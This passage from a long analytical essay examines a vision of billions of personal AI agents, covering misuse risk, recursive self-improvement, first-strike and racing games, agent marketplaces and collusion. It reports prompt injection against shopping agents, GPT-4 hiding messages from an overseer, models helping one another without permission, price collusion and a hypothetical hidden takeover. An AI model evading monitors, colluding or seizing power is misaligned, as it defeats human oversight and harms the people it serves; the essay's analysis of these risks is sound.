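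The rarity of past attacks is real evidence that few people want to commit them. But few people had the skill, so the record can't establish that *ps* is as low as one in 100 billion. Suppose that 180,000 experts, roughly the number of frequent authors that Sotos counted, had the ability to cause a catastrophe for thirty years, and none did. By a standard statistical rule, the highest yearly rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is three divided by 5.4 million expert-years, or about one in 1.8 million. The true rate could be far lower, but it would have to be more than 50,000 times lower to reach the one in 100 billion that a billion owners would need.

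Recent cases also give a less reassuring, though unclear, picture of demand. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. One group that Claude refused took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, told Gounder that the cases don't establish a link to any weapons program, since the same research can serve medicine or defense. These users were also trained scientists, so we can learn little about them from trials with novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that today's models are more capable.

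Zuckerberg's case for controlling materials is stronger. Even with perfect instructions, a person can't make anything without materials. Controls that stopped 99 in 100 attempts would reduce the risk as much as cutting the number of owners from a billion to ten million. But they would have to work in every country, and keep working as people used AI to find substitutes for the controlled materials.

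Faster cures would help too, if they arrived in time. After an attack, Sotos writes, someone must detect it, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold. If infections doubled every five days, 100 cases would become 100 million in 100 days. The first Covid vaccines received authorization about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. AI could shorten the design stage to almost nothing, but manufacturing and distribution would still take time. Sotos also warns that medicine could spread the ability to do harm. If a million hospital workers someday engineered viruses to treat patients, each worker's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk at 1%.

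Bostrom and Nielsen would object most to the promise to adjust. Societies made cars and aircraft safer by studying crashes, and each crash left nearly everyone alive to apply the lesson, but an engineered pandemic might not. If the first harms were small, Meta could tighten the rules for its hosted agents within a day, but it couldn't take back a model that people had already downloaded.

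## Could one owner overtake all the others?

Many owners can restrain one another only if none of them can pull far ahead of the rest. Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one, could let one owner do that. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

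A small lead can grow when AI systems improve themselves. Suppose a lab takes twelve months to build its first self-improving AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The second generation then takes six months, the third three months and the fourth six weeks. Another lab does the same but starts three months later. At month 15 the second lab is half a generation behind, at month 21 a whole generation, and at month 22.5 a generation and a half. The delay is still three months, but the first lab now makes much more progress in that time. Something has to slow the first lab down, since it would otherwise finish infinitely many generations by the end of the second year. The balance of power depends on how far ahead it gets before it slows.

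### A hundredfold gain from the same hardware

Zuckerberg takes this danger seriously. In Meta's August essay, he writes that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. With a fraction of the world's compute, that system could command more intelligence than "everyone else combined".

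The fraction is very small. If the system has a share *f* of the world's compute, its effective share is 100*f*, while everyone else has 1 − *f*. It exceeds them all when

100*f* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1/101,

which is just under 1%. For any other gain *m*, the threshold is 1/(*m* + 1).

| Gain the leader keeps to itself | Share of world compute needed to exceed everyone else |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33% |
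| 10-fold | 9% |
| 100-fold | 1% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.1% |

A person with an equal share of the world's compute would need about an eight-billion-fold gain to overtake everyone else combined. Any owner who did so would therefore almost certainly be a lab, a cloud company or a government.

The calculation assumes that intelligence adds up, which is only roughly true. A thousand average chess players voting on each move would lose to a grandmaster, so one owner might dominate with less than half the total intelligence. But a lab with most of the world's machine intelligence would depend on other people's power stations and chip factories, at least at first.

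Zuckerberg's remedy is for people to direct "the significant majority of intelligence" toward their own goals. Meta, other labs and cloud companies would build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while committing most of it to individuals. But a majority of the compute isn't necessarily a majority of the intelligence. Suppose the labs give people 80% and spend 20% on self-improvement. If the self-improving systems find the hundredfold gain and keep it, they outweigh people's agents by 25 to 1. For people to keep the majority, the labs would have to hold self-improvement below 1% of compute, and Zuckerberg says a lab that spends too little on it will fall behind.

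The remedy does work if everyone gets the improved software. When people's agents all run it, having 80% of the compute gives them 80% of the intelligence. The remedy therefore depends on labs sharing improvements almost as soon as they find them, but Zuckerberg's essay sets no deadline for that. Safety testing before each release would also leave everyone else's software behind the labs' own, and that gap would widen as research sped up.

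He writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", which would make the problem harder. That claim seems too strong, since a lab could direct such a system to work only on chip efficiency. But if he is right, people would be relying on a system with its own goals to share whatever it discovers. He accepts this as long as the balance of power favors people, but a hundredfold gain could end that advantage. He also considers that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time and their systems might check one another, but he sees no clear reason to expect those systems to be benevolent.

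Labs might have to change a lot to meet even the compute half of the remedy. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates how a lab might report its compute use. In the example, capabilities research takes 66% when the lab isn't trying to slow down. When it is trying, research takes 20% and customers get 51%, barely a majority. The figures are invented, but outsiders may be able to check real ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements the company has begun to publish.

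### The temptation to strike first

The alignment researcher Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that even if owners were evenly matched, one might try to take over. He assumes that developers have solved user alignment, so each system follows its owner's orders. Unless somebody prevents it, more and more people then get systems that can improve themselves, and eventually one owner tells a system to hide, improve itself and take over. The system might build robot factories underground or far from Earth, and wait until it had a working weapon. Herd thinks the first to do this would probably win, because setting off explosions by surprise is easier than stopping them.

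He calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others whatever they do, although all would be better off if nobody did. Herd doesn't assign payoffs, but these numbers have the right structure:

| One owner's payoff | Everyone else holds back | Somebody else strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Strikes | 4 | 1 |

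Striking gives a higher score in both columns, so a self-interested owner strikes. Every owner reasons the same way, so each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if nobody struck. People often escape such dilemmas by dealing with each other repeatedly and punishing anyone who cheats. Herd's game has only one round because the losers end up dead or powerless, so they can't punish the winner.

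Detection and retaliation can change the result. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the other owners notice an attack in time, identify the attacker and hit back, leaving the attacker with 0. Striking while everyone else holds back is then worth 4 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is less than the 3 from holding back if *q* is above 25%.

The game then becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each may chase a hare instead if he doubts the others. Holding back is now the best choice for an owner who expects everyone else to hold back, but striking is still better for one who expects an attack. Some owners would be in a stag hunt even without retaliation. Most people would probably rather live in a peaceful, prosperous world than rule it, and an owner with that preference might value a successful strike at 2 instead of 4.

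In a stag hunt with a billion players, it is still very hard to get everyone to cooperate. If *q* is 50%, striking is worth 2 when nobody else strikes and 1 when someone does. Holding back is worth 3 when nobody else strikes and 0 when someone does. If *p* is the probability that nobody else strikes, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and striking is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above 50%. With ten owners, that requires each of the other nine to have less than about a 7% chance of striking. With a hundred owners the limit is 0.7%, and with a billion it is about one in 1.4 billion. Even owners who would never attack out of greed might therefore strike because they fear that someone else will.

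Herd compares this with nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with only nine participants. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent systems could survive for a while, but not indefinitely unless the systems find new ways to cooperate. This is partly why he wants to stop such systems from spreading.

Herd's least convincing claim is that a hidden project could outgrow everyone else. An owner who starts with a millionth of the world's compute would need a millionfold gain to exceed the rest combined, and the rest are improving their systems too. Secret factories could add compute, but they would need energy, materials and time. A lab that already had several percent of the world's compute would be much better placed to try this than an ordinary person. But an owner might not need to exceed everyone else combined if one weapon could destroy them all.

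### Racing to be first

Labs are also tempted, like Alexander's Dr. Amoral, to skip safety testing while they build these systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that supporters of racing toward human-level AI treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. The paper argues instead that racing also increases the danger to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers less hope that self-interest will restrain anyone. In its model, players who fear coming second deploy early, however large the catastrophe they might cause.

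*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors affects the danger of a race to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

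Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or the team chooses full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Knowing more about one another makes things worse. If two teams know both capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

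Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a risk of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The teams in this model are developers. A billion people renting agents from Meta add no teams to the race, but an open-weight release may add a few by giving latecomers with enough compute a place to start. The model is therefore a stronger argument against Zuckerberg's wish for several competing frontier labs than against his wish for billions of users. It also offers some support for sharing access. With five teams and μ at 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.25 cuts the risk from 80% to 20%. Labs would have less reason to take chances if they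 believed that whoever won would give everyone access, but they would have to believe this before the race ended, and the winner could break its promise.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The testing organization METR has the best public evidence on whether self-improvement has begun. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration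 in the next year.

The size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Doubling the pace of AI progress seems to take far more than twice the research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers this from the published findings. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, and compute growth hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both research labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so a twofold to threefold speedup takes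 four to nine times the labor. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that effective labor has increased about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

This estimate makes the AI look very powerful, but it also means that an advantage in AI researchers produces a much smaller advantage in progress. By the same square-root rule, a rival with the same compute for experiments, but whose AI supplied half as much effective labor, would improve its algorithms about 71% as fast.

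METR's tests of public models also found rapid improvement. The tests measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

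Research also takes judgment, and models are weaker at that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Until AI can choose research directions well, people will remain involved in AI research and limit its speed.

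### How large a lead could become

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab would need a lead of about two years and seven months to have Zuckerberg's hundredfold advantage. A lab six months ahead would have a 2.4-fold advantage and would need 29% of the world's compute to exceed everyone else combined. These conversions are rough, because efficiency in training a model isn't the same as efficiency in running one.

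A lead of the same length is worth more when research is faster. If algorithms improved at twice that pace for everyone, or 36-fold a year, a six-month lead would give a sixfold advantage, and the threshold would fall to 14% of world compute. If only the leader doubled its pace, its advantage would grow from 2.4-fold to a hundredfold in about two years. If the leader improved three times as fast as the others, that growth would take about one year.

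Forecasters disagree about how much acceleration is coming. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation now looks closer, but he considers an intelligence explosion after it "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast.

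Owners may also find it hard to tell who is ahead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has seen the internal data. Rivals can count a lab's data centers from satellite photographs, but they may see no sign of a better algorithm until the lab uses it.

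### What slows a leader down

Limited compute for experiments is the most plausible brake. A lab with a million brilliant AI researchers still has to train models to find out which of their ideas work, and it has a limited number of chips. Davidson thinks the twofold speedup rules out the strongest version of this objection, in which extra labor hardly helps. But compute could still matter later, if research labor grew faster than the supply of chips. Some algorithms may also show their advantages only in very large training runs, which a lab can't do until it has built more data centers.

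Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues more generally that intelligence can't replace testing. In his model, a system picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β) × *r*.

Suppose a superintelligent system has a β of 0.9 and an ordinary one has 0.1. If one idea in ten is productive, the superintelligent system finds productive ideas 4.8 times as fast. However rare productive ideas become, its advantage can't exceed ninefold, the ratio of the two β values. Each test also takes the same time whoever runs it. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when they were fast, as in software.

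The ninefold ceiling results largely from how the model defines intelligence, since no system can have a β above 1. The model also doesn't let a smarter system invent quicker tests. The model's point about physical experiments is stronger, and it applies to new chips, factories and weapons. It applies less to better algorithms, because much of that work happens on computers, where Luuk concedes that these limits are weaker. He found that even there, compulsory delays for authorization cut the superintelligent system's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. But a lab in a race would have to impose such delays on itself, or a government would have to impose them.

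Rivals can also catch up by copying. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy and absorb innovations within months, and open-weight models have stayed within about six to ten months of the best released models. If that continued, no lab could keep a hundredfold gain for long, and his remedy would look much better. But this record comes from a period when labs sold access to most of their best work, so rivals could study it and train on its outputs. A lab that used its best system only for its own research would give rivals much less to copy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

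Several labs are now using AI to speed up their research, which makes it less likely that one of them will leave all the others behind. But a few labs could keep pace with one another and still leave behind the billions of people who are supposed to hold them in check. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and use roughly 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary user.

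## How would personal agents deal with one another?

Most personal agents would spend their time buying things, arranging meetings and settling small disagreements with other people's agents, and would never take part in a struggle for dominance. Researchers have begun to test these everyday dealings, mostly in simulated markets and once with real goods.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Nadia tells her agent to buy a used cargo bike for at most $400, and Tom tells his agent to sell one for at least $300.

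Nadia's agent has to find Tom's. It can search a marketplace, or post a request and wait for offers. Either way, it depends on descriptions that the sellers' agents wrote, and some of those will be false.

It then has to check that the other agent acts for a real person with a real bike. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) expects two approaches. Some platforms will be walled gardens, where people log in before dealing, but one logged-in person could still run many agents. Others will ask for proof of personhood, such as a biometric check that ties an account to one human. This works only if most people adopt it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that agents with unique identifiers could build up reputations, as sellers on online marketplaces do.

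The two agents can agree on any price between $300 and $400, so each tries to hide its owner's limit. Nadia's agent might reveal her limit to a clever questioner or concede too soon.

At some point both sides have to commit. If Nadia's agent can commit without asking her, it may buy something she would have turned down. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial in which agents traded employees' belongings. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. But an agent that asks about everything saves little time. Commitments that agents can cancel for free cause a different problem. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later.

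Google has launched a payment protocol in which agents carry cryptographically signed "mandates". It developed the protocol with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). A mandate can show that Nadia allowed the payment, but not that the bike's brakes work. She would be safer if somebody held the money until she had seen the bike.

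If the bike's frame turns out to be cracked, Tom's agent may claim that it mentioned the crack. A marketplace could check its own record of the messages, but two agents that dealt directly would have only their own logs. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Even with such frameworks, few people would go to court over a $350 bike.

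### What happened when agents traded

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market to test the whole process. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents dealt with agents for 300 invented businesses, either restaurants or contractors. The customers' agents could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a plate of flautas in a place with live music. A purchase was worth

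*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

to the customer. *V* is the value of having the request met, *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it didn't, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a $10 plate with live music was worth $12 to the customer, and a $10 plate without music was worth minus $10.

When the researchers gave the agents the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and they did worse still when they got more search results. In the restaurant market, going from three search results to a hundred cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

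Every model also tended to choose the first offer it received, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by responding faster than by improving its food.

The researchers also let businesses cheat. Some claimed fake awards, and others used prompt injection, which means hiding text in a description so that an agent may mistake it for an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent all their payments to businesses that used prompt injection. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well wait for a second offer. But the difference between models is a bad sign for people who run small models at home, since their agents would be the easiest to cheat.

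In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had Claude interview them about which real goods they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on the company's messaging system without human help and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market in parallel for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

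The people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. The trial was small, and the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, so strangers with more money at stake might bargain more ruthlessly. Still, the result undermines Zuckerberg's argument that people will adopt only agents that serve them well, because these participants couldn't tell how well their agents had served them.

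Earlier in 2025, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues) had found a similar gap among nine older models that haggled over cars, electronics and real estate. Some agents exceeded their owners' budgets, paid more than the retail price, sold below cost or kept bargaining without reaching a deal. Buyers' agents also got smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, although their instructions were to get the lowest price.

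A better model doesn't always get the better deal, however. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew something about future demand bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. More capable models did make fewer blunders. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the best group in none.

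But the division of the gains depended more on which company had made the model. When models from the same company bargained with each other, buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model got only 27% when it sold to the other companies' best models. A very capable agent could therefore still negotiate poorly for its owner.

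How patient each agent was told to be had the largest influence, and an owner can set this for free. This might help people who can't afford the best model or much compute. But both agents in the experiment knew how patient the other was, and in real life an owner would have to convince the other side that their agent was patient. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

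### Two neighbors and a party

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy and took little time or money, a polluter and a neighbor could make a private deal without any regulation. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make bargaining that easy. Obadia (2026), in a paper for the British research agency ARIA, similarly imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that find partners, negotiate and check results with little time or expense. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, also expects the time and money these tasks take to fall dramatically, but notes that much depends on whether agents work within one company's platform or across several.

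Noise is one of Krier's examples. Suppose Ana wants to hold a loud party, which is worth $60 to her. On Saturday, a quiet night is worth $40 to her neighbor Ben. On Sunday it is worth $90 to him, because he starts work at five the next morning. Their agents could reach these deals:

| | If Ben has a right to quiet | If Ana has a right to make noise |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Party; Ana pays Ben $50 | Party; nobody pays |
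| Sunday | No party; nobody pays | No party; Ben pays Ana $75 |

Whoever has the right, Ana holds the party on Saturday but not on Sunday, because it is worth more than the quiet only on Saturday. The right only determines who pays. Without any rule or deal, Ana would have held both parties, and a ban on loud parties would have stopped both.

Neighbors seldom make such deals because negotiating takes time and feels awkward. If Ben has a right to quiet, the Saturday deal makes the two of them $20 better off in total. That isn't enough to justify a conversation that costs each of them $15 in time and embarrassment, but it is enough if their agents can settle the matter for a few cents. Krier extends the idea to traffic. A delivery truck's agent might pay to enter a street where a child has asthma, or find that another route is cheaper.

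This works less well when one neighbor is poor. Suppose Ben needs his sleep just as badly but can't pay more than $30. If Ana has the right to make noise, she holds the Sunday party, because he can't match the $60 it is worth to her. If he has the right to quiet, he can still refuse her offer, so whether he sleeps now depends on who holds the right. Krier acknowledges that wealth affects the outcome and that society has to choose the starting rights. He would begin with existing law, let people settle some community questions by equal votes instead of money, and subsidize agents for people who can't afford them. A subsidized agent would negotiate well for Ben, but he would still have $30 less than Ana would need to give up the party.

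Hidden information can also prevent a deal. Suppose Ben has the right to quiet on Saturday and would accept as little as $40 to give it up. His agent thinks the party is equally likely to be worth $60 or $100 to Ana. Asking for $60 guarantees him a gain of $20, while asking for $100 gains him $60 half the time, or $30 on average. A loyal agent therefore asks for $100, and half the time it loses a deal that would have helped both of them. It could come back later with a lower price, but Ana's agent would expect that and might hold out even if the party were worth $100 to her. Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable AI may not solve this problem, because it comes from the incentive to keep information private. Software that let Ana's agent prove what the party was worth to her might help in some cases, though she would be reluctant to use it if the party were worth $100.

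Larger groups have to deal with holdouts. Krier suggests that neighbors form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. The club then makes one offer, and if it succeeds, everyone gets the same amount. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, but a neighbor can gain if everyone has to agree. Suppose three neighbors would accept $10, $10 and $30. The payment has to be $30 each, or $90 in total. If the third neighbor claims to need $40, the total rises to $120. A host who values the party at $150 will still pay, so the exaggeration earns that neighbor an extra $10. Krier would also charge people who repeatedly name very high prices. This would discourage exaggeration, but it might also penalize someone who suffers more than the others.

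Some people affected by a deal may have no agent. If Clara lives on the other side of Ana's house and doesn't use one, Ana and Ben can agree to a party that keeps her awake. Easier bargaining might leave her worse off than before, because neighbors who once needed a noise rule might stop enforcing it.

A reader of Krier's essay replied that some friction is useful. When a job application takes effort, sending one shows interest, but AI lets people send hundreds. The same could happen to complaints about noise. Krier says bargaining can't stop someone who wants to release a pathogen. He leaves that to the state, which would also enforce the agents' contracts.

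### When many agents interact

Some failures appear only when many agents deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, sorts such systems by who governs them. An insurer that uses several agents to process claims governs them all and can change or stop any of them. Companies whose agents meet in a shared marketplace can agree on common rules, but none can control the others' agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and failures can spread through a whole population of them.

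The framework assumes that an organization governs at least one of the agents, so it doesn't directly analyze dealings between two neighbors. Its categories still help show what Zuckerberg's plan would change. If Meta hosted both neighbors' agents, it could set rules for both, although it couldn't watch them in the private mode. If both neighbors ran open-weight models at home, nobody could set rules for both agents.

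Agents can come into conflict even when each serves its owner faithfully, because the owners want different things. In one set of tests of 15 models that Hammond and colleagues describe, AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even with the most advanced models, the shared resource survived only 54% of the time. When one agent in this kind of test starts to take too much, the others often take more too. The tests date from 2024, and newer models may show more restraint, but an owner who told an agent to catch as many fish as possible would be asking it to overfish.

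Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else. In 2017, German gas stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices in response to competitors. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, the software raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all areas with some competition. That software was much simpler than today's agents. Bansal and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs of language-model agents colluded.

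Agents can keep prices high without communicating, because they react quickly to each other's prices. Suppose two stations each earn $500 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price slightly, it takes nearly all the customers and earns $1,000 a day until the other responds, after which both earn $200 a day. If the response takes a week, the price cutter gains $3,500 before its profits fall, and it takes almost twelve days at the lower level to lose that gain. If the response takes an hour, the price cutter gains $21 and loses it within two hours. So neither station's agent has much reason to cut its price, and drivers pay more.

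Monitoring agents' messages might not reveal deliberate collusion either. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Stronger models did better than weaker ones.

In a cascade, an error or attack spreads from agent to agent. If every infected agent infects one more in each round, the number doubles, and one infected agent leads to more than a million after 20 rounds. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of up to a million agents in which one manipulated image spread in roughly this way through routine conversations. Agents can also start a cascade without an attacker. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed for $24 million. Stock markets have had more damaging episodes, which exchanges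 limit by halting trading, but personal agents on the open internet would have no exchange to halt them.

Threats are harder to deal with because agents need to be able to make believable promises, and an agent that can do that can also make believable threats. Two agents can trust each other more if each can bind itself to keep a promise, perhaps through software that its owner can't override. Hammond and colleagues note, however, that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would work better if criminals could prove that they would unlock the files afterward.

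If agents make bargaining easy, small threats could become profitable too. If Ana has a right to make noise, her agent might offer, for $20 a week, to cancel drum practice that she never intended to do. Ben's agent could protect him by committing never to pay for such things, which would make the threat pointless. But if Ana's agent has already committed to carrying out the threat, she has to practice the drums and Ben has to listen. This would be a nuisance between neighbors, but similar commitments by the agents of armed states could start a war that neither side wanted.

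### Copies of one model

Billions of people might own agents that run on a handful of models, so the agents would be less independent than their owners. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance of falling for a new scam. If their mistakes are independent, about ten fall for it, and the chance that even fifty do is negligible. If they are copies with the same blind spots, there is a 99% chance that none falls for it and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten either way, but a scammer who tries a hundred different scams on the copies has a 63% chance of fooling all thousand with at least one of them.

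Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions may fail together if they rely on the same models. Copies of one model would therefore be poor checks on one another.

Similarity can, however, help agents coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules tell drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

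Copies might also find it easier to cooperate, even when they shouldn't. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own copy can reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so it should cooperate. Some philosophers and game theorists defend this reasoning. It could make agents less tempted to attack one another first. But two gas stations' agents could use it to keep prices high, and agents for a buyer and a seller might settle on terms that suited the agents rather than their owners.

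Models have already helped one another without permission, as OpenAI's models did through hidden message boards. The evidence from markets is much weaker. In Anthropic's trial, one employee let her agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent replied that it was delighted they were going to "a fellow Claude". The exchange was harmless and probably playful, but the seller's agent was supposed to be working for the seller.

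Owners could reduce the danger by choosing agents from different companies. Liang and Xu's results suggest that different companies' models behave differently, at least when they bargain. But companies train their models on much of the same data, and some train them on one another's outputs, so competitors' agents may share more blind spots than their owners expect.

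## How would personal agents affect courts, public agencies and elections?

When an agent files a lawsuit, appeals a benefit decision or objects to a new building, an official has to read the filing and respond, whereas two neighbors' agents can settle a dispute over a party without creating work for anyone else. Many public systems rely on the effort of filing to limit demand. A complaint form may deter tenants with good complaints as well as those with weak ones. An agent can complete the form in a minute, so the office may receive more complaints without having more staff to handle them.

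In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about five times its usual number of submissions because people sent in stories written by AI. It temporarily stopped accepting submissions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) compares this with the position of US federal courts, which can't stop accepting cases and can't get more permanent judges without an act of Congress.

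Suppose an office can decide 100 cases a day. If it receives 95, it keeps up. If it receives 120, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a year of 250 working days, 5,000 cases are waiting, and a new case waits 50 working days to be decided. If filings then fall back to 95 a day, the backlog shrinks by only five cases a day and takes four years to clear. Long waits used to make some people withdraw, but an owner whose agent handles the wait has little reason to withdraw.

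### What has changed in courts and tribunals

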